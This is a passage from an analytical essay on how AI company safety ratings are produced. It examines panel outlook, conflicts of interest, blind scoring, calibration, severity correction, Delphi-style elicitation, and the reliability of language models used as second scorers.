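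The headline result that no company did better than a C+ depends on one domain, existential safety. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is an average of six domain scores, which therefore add up to 15.96. Its D+ for existential safety represents a score between 1.3 and 1.7, so its other five domains average between 2.85 and 2.93. Without existential safety, Anthropic would get a B− instead of a C+, and OpenAI would rise from a C to a C+, with an average between 2.40 and 2.48.

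The nine companies would stay in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are so close that they might swap. A shared outlook could still have influenced the other domains, for instance through the weight reviewers gave to tests for dangerous abilities, and this calculation cannot remove that influence. But a critic who objects only to the institute's interest in extinction has more reason to dispute how low the grades are than which company came first.

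This fits with the institute's campaigning. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) describes frontier AI development as "unsafe and unaccountable", and in February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Low grades across the industry support the case for regulation, whichever company comes top. The reviewers assign the grades, but the institute's staff choose the reviewers, companies, indicators and evidence, and write the summary that most journalists read.

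### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest usually ties an assessor to one company, so it can distort a ranking more directly than a shared outlook can. For example, SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this both where they list the companies and where they report G42's position.

The connection could have raised G42's scores in two ways. The assessors may have been lenient towards a document that their colleagues had worked on. Or the framework may really have met more of the criteria because some of the people who worked on it knew what SaferAI looks for. In that case the scores would be correct under the rubric, but other companies might reasonably complain that they had no such help.

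Leniency alone could have put G42 in third place only if it was fairly widespread. G42 leads Meta by three points overall, or 12 points on a single dimension. If all the extra points were in governance, where G42 got 38%, and the 20 criteria had equal weights, the assessors would have had to give 50% instead of 25% on about half of the criteria. SaferAI publishes its quotations and reasons, so an outsider could look for leniency on that scale. The conflict also affects only SaferAI's rating, because the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade G42.

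Klyman, one of the transparency index's lead authors, began a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose on their first page that all scores were final before then, that Klyman had no further involvement, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. But people usually discuss a job before they start it, so those talks could have overlapped with the scoring. Google's score fell by six points from the previous edition, which does not suggest favouritism, though most of the indicators had changed and several other companies' scores fell further.

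Bommasani's review is a good check on favouritism, since a colleague with no link to Google can see whether the company got points it didn't earn. It is a weaker check on correlated errors, because Bommasani has worked on the index since its first edition and would probably share any misreading built into the team's approach.

The Future of Life Institute selected its panel partly for "absence of conflicts of interest", but doesn't describe how it checked. It asks more of the companies it surveys, which have to disclose any financial, governance or commercial ties to the outsiders who test their models. The institute could easily publish a table of any similar ties its seven reviewers have.

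The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna as board members, and both have links to Google DeepMind, one of the companies the institute rates. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories describes Krakovna as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Board members don't grade companies, and Google DeepMind's third place and D for existential safety hardly suggest special treatment. The index would still be more useful to readers if it mentioned these links.

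### Critics, and the case for the raters

Critics have challenged this outlook more often in the institute's campaigns than in its grades. Futurism noted that the superintelligence statement treats superintelligence as achievable, though some experts doubted this or thought it was a long way off. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* presented the statement as a sign of how deeply divided the field had become. Mistral's complaint about how the index treats open weights concerns values as much as evidence.

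Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the panel itself. One reviewer called the domain on current harms "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Another found the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities too narrow, and their focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". These objections resemble those of researchers who think talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting.

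The institute largely accepts the point about current harms. It acknowledges that benchmarks miss problems such as wrongful deaths, AI-related psychosis, effects on education and environmental damage, and that its grades therefore probably understate the harm. The 2026 edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, and the institute plans to broaden the domain further. It also concedes that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments".

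Practical constraints limit how varied a panel can be. Few people can judge whether a test for bioweapon abilities is adequate, and many of them have worked with one another or for the companies. Excluding everyone who has signed a statement about extreme risks would rule out more than half of the present panel, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers. Reviewers with similar training can also reach different judgments. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study all trained in the United States but disagreed about what a good answer was.

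Reviewers can also agree because the evidence is clear. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published no safety framework, and reviewers of almost any outlook would give them low grades in that domain. A shared outlook matters more when the evidence is less clear. For example, several reviewers doubted that studying a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning would be enough to control it. A panel with more researchers who work on those methods might have graded the leading companies' strategies higher.

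Anyone who suspects the panel of bias can partly test for it, because the institute publishes its grading sheets. A group of sceptics could grade the nine companies from the same sheets, and any large differences would show where outlook matters. Agreement between the panels would be reassuring about the reviewers but not about the sheets, since both panels would have relied on them.

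## Procedures that keep scores independent and comparable

Rating organisations can keep one assessor's score from influencing another's and hold everyone to the same standard, even though all assessors have training and opinions. Most of these procedures take little time compared with collecting the evidence. Scoring everything twice takes much longer, so an organisation with few staff has to decide which scores to check.

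### Scoring before looking

The simplest safeguard is for every assessor to record a score and a reason before hearing anyone else's. This prevents early scores from swaying later ones and preserves the first-round scores needed to measure agreement. For example, in *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well AI systems that act in the physical world recognise danger, two experts separately passed or failed 400 responses and then settled their disagreements. The agreement figures come from their initial judgments.

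If two people are going to score an item anyway, having both submit written scores before they discuss it adds almost no work. In Stelmakh and colleagues' conference trial, where all reviewers submitted written reviews before any discussion, the first speaker had no detectable advantage.

Hiding the first score from the second assessor is a bigger change for an organisation like SaferAI, whose reviewers read finished entries. It stops the second assessor from anchoring on the first score or deferring to it, but it takes longer because they have to work out a score instead of checking one.

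A faster version gives the second assessor the quotations from the company's framework but hides the first assessor's score and reasons. The second assessor doesn't have to search for evidence, but will miss any passage the first one missed. Catching overlooked evidence requires a second search of the documents, which an organisation might do only for a sample of entries.

### A common standard

Before scoring begins, assessors can calibrate by scoring the same practice cases, comparing their answers and agreeing on what each step of the scale means. This should reduce misreadings of the rubric and differences in how strictly assessors score. SaferAI's assessors could consult a sheet of example passages as they score, each with an agreed score and the reason for it.

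Practice cases near the middle of the scale are probably the most useful. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) expect graders to have the most trouble telling apart the middle tiers of their A-to-F scale, and SaferAI's 25% and 50% scores are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Tying the ends of the scale to something familiar also helps. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a proposal like the typical output of a language model and 5 meant one like the work of a full-time safety researcher.

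The evidence that calibration works is mixed. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists spent 90 minutes calibrating and still agreed poorly. Li and colleagues interviewed a mental-health specialist who relied on repeated group discussions and found them "extremely hard to organize" because the experts were rarely free at the same time.

Assessors can also score every company on one indicator before moving on to the next. This makes uneven standards easier to notice, and should weaken the rater effect that Berg and colleagues found in ESG ratings, where a rater's overall view of a company influences its scores in specific categories. An assessor who has just read twelve clauses on external audits is comparing those clauses, and has less reason to think about whether Meta is a responsible company.

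Assessors should score the companies in a random order that changes with each indicator. If the order is always alphabetical and an assessor grows stricter while working down the list, xAI will always be scored most strictly. Assessors can miss context when they score one indicator at a time, because a weak sentence about pausing development may depend on a strong definition ten pages earlier. Reading each framework from start to finish before scoring should prevent most of these mistakes.

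### Old cases in a new edition

The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a decline in transparency. Some of it certainly is, since AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. But the team had also changed all but nine of the 100 indicators, and it's impossible to tell from the published averages how much of the fall came from harder indicators.

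Re-scoring some of the previous edition's documents would help separate these causes. In the following invented example, the same companies appear in both editions.

| Documents | Rubric | When scored | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | Last year's | Last year | 50 |
| Last year's | Last year's | This year | 54 |
| Last year's | This year's | This year | 42 |
| This year's | This year's | This year | 45 |

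The published average fell from 50 to 45 even though the companies improved by three points. The new rubric lowered scores by 12 points. The first two rows differ only in when the assessors did the scoring, so the assessors have become four points more lenient.

Rescoring a sample of old entries is enough to detect a large shift in scoring. Staff can mix them with new entries so that assessors don't treat them differently, though assessors may recognise a document they scored a year ago. Suppose the differences between an assessor's first and second scores for the same entry have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 30 old entries, the average change has a standard error of 20 / √30, or 3.7 points, so a drift of ten points would be clear, but a drift of four could be chance.

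### Correcting for severity

If some assessors are consistently stricter than others, an organisation can estimate the difference and remove it. Educational testers do this with the many-facet Rasch model, which treats a score as the result of several separate influences. For a yes-or-no indicator, if p is the probability that an assessor gives a company the point,

log(p / (1 − p)) = company's level − indicator's difficulty − assessor's severity.

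Scales with more steps need another term for how hard each step is to reach. A computer estimates all the terms together from the full set of scores, and the organisation then reports each company's level after removing the effect of the assessor's severity.

The logarithm makes severity matter most in doubtful cases. An assessor who is stricter than average by 0.5 on this scale gives the point 38% of the time when an average assessor would give it 50% of the time, and 85% of the time when an average assessor would give it 90% of the time. This is more realistic than adding a fixed number of points to all of a strict assessor's scores, because strictness makes little difference when the evidence is clear.

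The method works only if assessors score some of the same entries. If Ana scores six companies, Ben scores six others, and Ben's scores are ten points lower, he may be stricter or his companies may be worse. Comparing their scores for the same entries would distinguish the two explanations.

The overlap can be indirect. For example, on the Future of Life Institute's panel, reviewer P might grade both governance and existential safety, Q only governance, and R only existential safety. If Q averages 0.4 grade points below P on governance, and R averages 0.2 above P on existential safety, then Q is about 0.6 points harsher than R, assuming P is equally strict in both domains. If no reviewer links two domains, nobody can tell whether the lower grades in one come from harsher reviewers.

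Small panels give rough estimates. If a reviewer grades nine companies in one domain, and each grade has a random error of 0.7 grade points, the reviewer's average grade has a standard error of 0.7 / √9 = 0.23 grade points. A correction based on that average could therefore be mostly noise if it is smaller than about half a grade point.

The correction also raises an objection of principle, because it treats a reviewer's opinion as an error. A reviewer may give low grades because the whole industry's plans seem inadequate, and the institute chose its reviewers to make this kind of judgment. Removing that opinion does no harm when the grades are used to rank companies, but it discards part of what the expert was asked to contribute when they are used to decide whether the best company deserves a C+ or a D. An organisation could publish both the corrected and uncorrected grades.

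### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, a form of structured expert elicitation, dates from the mid-twentieth century. Experts answer a questionnaire alone, and a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons. They then answer again, sometimes for several rounds. In its classic form the experts never meet, so they don't know which opinion came from the most senior person.

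The IDEA protocol is a more recent method, named after its four steps. Experts *investigate* the question and privately record a first answer, see one another's answers and *discuss* the differences, then privately *estimate* again. The coordinator *aggregates* the second answers, usually by averaging them. The experts don't have to agree, so nobody has to change their answer to finish the task.

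Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to grade companies' safety frameworks with their rubric, which has seven criteria and 21 indicators. In a Delphi study, participants would grade each criterion and give their reasons, receive the combined grades and anonymous summaries of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and then have the chance to revise their grades. In a survey, independent experts would grade separately and the organiser would report the average. In an audit, the graders would get access to confidential information and to staff.

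None of the main ratings uses this rubric. The Future of Life Institute's panel resembles the survey, though it has seven reviewers and Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20. None of the main raters describes running a Delphi study or an audit of this kind. The institute's reviewers already grade separately, so it could turn its panel into an IDEA exercise fairly easily by adding a meeting and a second round of grades.

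Delphi studies take time and coordination, and busy experts may drop out. Alaga and colleagues also warn that participants may move towards the "leading" experts instead of the best arguments. Anonymous summaries reduce this risk, but a workshop brings it back. Even when answers are anonymous, participants can still move towards the average. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students converged on one another's estimates without the group becoming more accurate. Convergence within a Delphi panel is therefore poor evidence that the method has worked, and a second panel separately reaching the same answer is better evidence.

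Baig and colleagues ran a test close to this one, using a procedure they compare to IDEA. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals, with four researchers for each set of three. The four scored alone, split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partner and then revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher agreed with the members of the *other* pair on which of two proposals was better. Guessing would give 50%.

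| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The rise from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues emphasise combines the effect of discussion with the effect of keeping only the judgments people felt sure about. Across all judgments, discussion did not bring the separate pairs closer together, and Pier and colleagues found the same with grant panels. Discussion may have helped for confident judgments, but the rise from 59% to 68% is based on only about 70 comparisons at each stage, so it could be chance.

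Another result in favour of discussion is that agreement was only 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' first scores instead of letting them talk. The recorded conversations suggest why talking might help. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by cause. About a third arose because someone had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or didn't know of earlier research, and a partner can correct most of these problems on the spot. Another 44% came from different priorities or different expectations about what would work, which a short conversation is much less likely to settle.

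The benchmark's makers discarded most of the judgments that nobody felt sure about. A rating organisation can't do this, because every company needs a score on every indicator. It could still ask assessors to record their confidence and send the doubtful entries to a third person.

Several small groups may be better than one large meeting. Baig and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues, in which the combined answers from a few separate debates were more accurate than the average of a large crowd. A panel of eight could meet as two groups of four, and the difference between the groups' grades would show readers how much the grades depend on who is in each group.

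### Reviewers from outside

Blind scoring and discussion do little to catch a mistake that everyone in an organisation makes for the same reason. Catching it requires someone with different training or a different outlook. The organisation could send a sample of entries, with the rubric and the company documents, to a risk manager from aviation or to a researcher who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. If the outsider follows the rubric and still disagrees with the scores, the rubric's wording is probably ambiguous. If the outsider agrees with the scores but objects to the criterion, the objection is evidence about whether the criterion measures what it should.

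Such people are hard to find. Alaga and colleagues note that few experts know enough to grade a framework, and an outsider who doesn't may disagree only because they misunderstand the subject.

Alaga and colleagues also propose an audit in which auditors could interview staff and watch safety tests. The auditors might discover that a test is too easy or that a company ignores its own policy, which reviewers can't learn from public documents. But audits are slow and expensive, auditors would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company has to cooperate. If the company also commissions the audit, as Alaga and colleagues suggest it might, the auditors have an incentive to please it.

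### Publishing individual grades

Publishing each reviewer's grades would let readers see disagreement that an average hides and let other researchers look for harsh or lenient reviewers. Baig and colleagues identify their ten researchers only as R0 to R9, report how often each agreed with others, and share the underlying data with AI safety researchers on request. Alaga and colleagues suggest that a survey report could include the variance of the grades on each criterion and the graders' reasons.

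The case for confidentiality is that reviewers may grade a company more gently if it can see who gave it an F, since some may want research access or a job there. Anonymous labels such as R0 would not protect the Future of Life Institute's reviewers very well, because a reader who knows their fields could identify them from the domains each one graded.

A safer option is to publish the grades for each company and domain in order from highest to lowest, without reviewer labels. Readers would see that a company's D for existential safety came from, say, a C, two Ds, a D− and an F. They could not follow one reviewer across domains, because the order would not depend on who gave which grade. With nine companies and six domains, this would be a table of 54 short lists. Outsiders still couldn't correct for how harshly each reviewer grades, but the institute could do so and publish the result.

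### Language models as second scorers

A language model could score every company on every criterion in an afternoon, so full double scoring would take little effort. How well this works seems to depend on how much judgment the task requires.

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test the harder kind. They selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one at least two points higher than the other, and asked 19 AI models to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

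The human figure is an estimate because there was often no other researcher who had scored both proposals in a pair. In those cases, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Each model's result has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so most of the models' results could not be distinguished from guessing.

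Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored near chance on this test, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the failures occurred because some models' answers depended on which proposal came first, with their stated probabilities shifting by as much as 25 percentage points. Others occurred because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs. A rating organisation that used a model would need to run similar checks, such as changing the order of companies to see whether the scores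 change.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models, which couldn't search the web.

Much of the work in a safety rating is closer to checking a document than to predicting which research will matter, and models can be good at such checks. In the smaller part of *EmbodiSafety*, the judge checks responses for specific items, such as the source of a risk and the right next action. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrongly passed only three of the 51 responses that the experts had failed (5.9%).

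A scorer can have a high agreement rate and still be useless when one answer is rare. In a small pilot study, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of one author. The model matched 72.2% of the author's labels for safety risk, but answering "no risk" every time would have matched 79.6%. Kappa was 0.14, and the model found none of the 11 risky items. An organisation that wants a model to find the few companies with a real audit commitment should separately measure how many of those companies the model finds.

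### Ten models are not ten opinions

Averaging scores from several models provides less evidence than averaging scores from the same number of independent judges, because the models' mistakes overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. They estimated that the ten provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the formula for correlated errors, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

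*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a larger panel on three tests of language reasoning. All 32 models gave the same verdict and disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one test, eight in another and four in the third. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such items would have been far below one. Some items may be hard for everyone. A majority vote of all 32 models beat the best single model on only one of the three tests.

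More computation or a different design may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for scoring agreed with each other more than with human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. They also tended to score lower than the human raters, perhaps partly because they gave top marks less readily.

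Agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking their judgments against people's. In *Before You Continue* (2026), a study of whether AI assistants notice urgent danger, two automated judges agreed on 952 of 986 responses, for a kappa of 0.93. When one person audited a different, largely automated set of labels from the same study, kappa was 0.53. The two figures cover different responses, so they aren't directly comparable, but high agreement between automated judges doesn't show that a person would agree with them.

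### A model that scores its own maker

Using Claude to score Anthropic or GPT to score OpenAI creates a conflict of interest. The nearest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which models marked other models' work on tests with known answers, without seeing the answer key. When a judge made the same mistake as the model it was marking, it marked the wrong answer as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, and in some cases significantly overrated models from the same provider.

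That mechanism doesn't apply directly to company policies, because a framework isn't a set of answers that the judge could also have given. But a model trained by Anthropic may have learned Anthropic's ideas about what a good safety policy contains, and may give higher scores to a policy written in those terms. The transparency index team avoided most of this problem by using its Claude agent only to search for evidence and having people do the scoring.

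It is better to have every model score every company, including its own maker, and measure any favouritism. If models skip their own makers, different models score different companies, and any difference in how strictly they score affects the ranking. Suppose Claude gives Anthropic 40% and the other companies an average of 30%, while GPT gives Anthropic 34% and the same companies 28%. Claude scores the other companies two points higher than GPT does on average, but it puts Anthropic ten points ahead of them, while GPT puts it six points ahead. The four-point difference might mean that Claude favours its maker or that GPT underrates a competitor, so the comparison needs a third model or, preferably, some human scores.

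For now, a model seems most useful for flagging scores that need a second look. It can score every entry, and a person can recheck any entry where its score is more than one step from the assessor's. People still decide the published score, so a biased model wastes some time but doesn't directly change the ranking. The danger is that assessors start to treat unflagged scores as confirmed.

### A protocol for 780 scores

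Suppose an organisation must score 12 companies on 65 criteria and can score only 20% of the entries twice. Ana scores the 45 criteria outside governance, and Ben scores the 20 governance criteria, much as SaferAI's researchers divided the work. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Ana and Ben both score ten practice entries from a company that is not in the rating, discuss them and write down what they decide. These scores don't count towards the agreement figures.
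2. They score their own criteria one at a time across all 12 companies, in random order, and lock the scores.
3. A colleague then draws 156 entries at random, taking 13 for each company: four on governance and nine on other criteria. Drawing them this late means that Ana and Ben can't be more careful with the entries they know someone will check.
4. Ana scores the 48 governance entries in the sample and Ben scores the other 108. They work from the company documents and can't see each other's scores, reasons or quotations.
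5. The colleague calculates agreement from the locked scores. Ana and Ben then discuss their disagreements and record whether each came from a missed passage, a misreading or ambiguous wording. If the wording was ambiguous, they make a rule and apply it to all 12 companies.
6. To check for drift, they re-score 30 entries from the last edition under the old rubric.

The second scores add 156 to the original 780, and the practice and drift checks add another 50. If each takes 15 minutes, these 206 extra scores will take about 52 hours, plus time for the discussions. Scoring all 780 entries twice would take 195 extra hours, not counting the practice and drift checks.

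If Ana and Ben give the same score on 117 of the 156 sampled entries, they agree 75% of the time, and the rate for all 780 entries is probably within six percentage points of that. The sample also shows whether one of them is stricter. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 20 points for the difference between their scores on the same entry.

| Difference between Ana and Ben on | Entries scored by both | Margin of error (95%) |
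|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 156 | ±3 points |
| Governance | 48 | ±6 points |
| The other three dimensions | 108 | ±4 points |
| One company | 13 | ±11 points |
| One company's governance | 4 | ±20 points |

The governance row adds a comparison of the two scorers on the same governance entries, which SaferAI's division of labour leaves out. If Ben scores them ten points higher than Ana does, the organisation will notice and can correct for it. The sample has only two or three companies per criterion, so the organisation would have to pool results from several editions to tell which individual criteria are unreliable.

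The sample can also be used to estimate how many errors remain. If discussion changes 16 of the 156 first scores, a similar share of the 624 unchecked scores, about 64, probably needs changing too, though the true number could be between 40 and 100. The organisation can publish this estimate and extend the double scoring if the number is too high. The estimate doesn't include mistakes that Ana and Ben both make, so an outside assessor should also score some of the sample, perhaps 39 entries.

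A random sample is not enough to check close rankings. Anthropic led OpenAI by about one point in SaferAI's ratings because of its governance score, and four governance entries for each company are too few to test that lead. The organisation could ask Ana to score all 20 governance criteria for both companies. Eight of those 40 entries are already in the sample, so she would need to score 32 more to show whether the order of the top two depends on who did the scoring.
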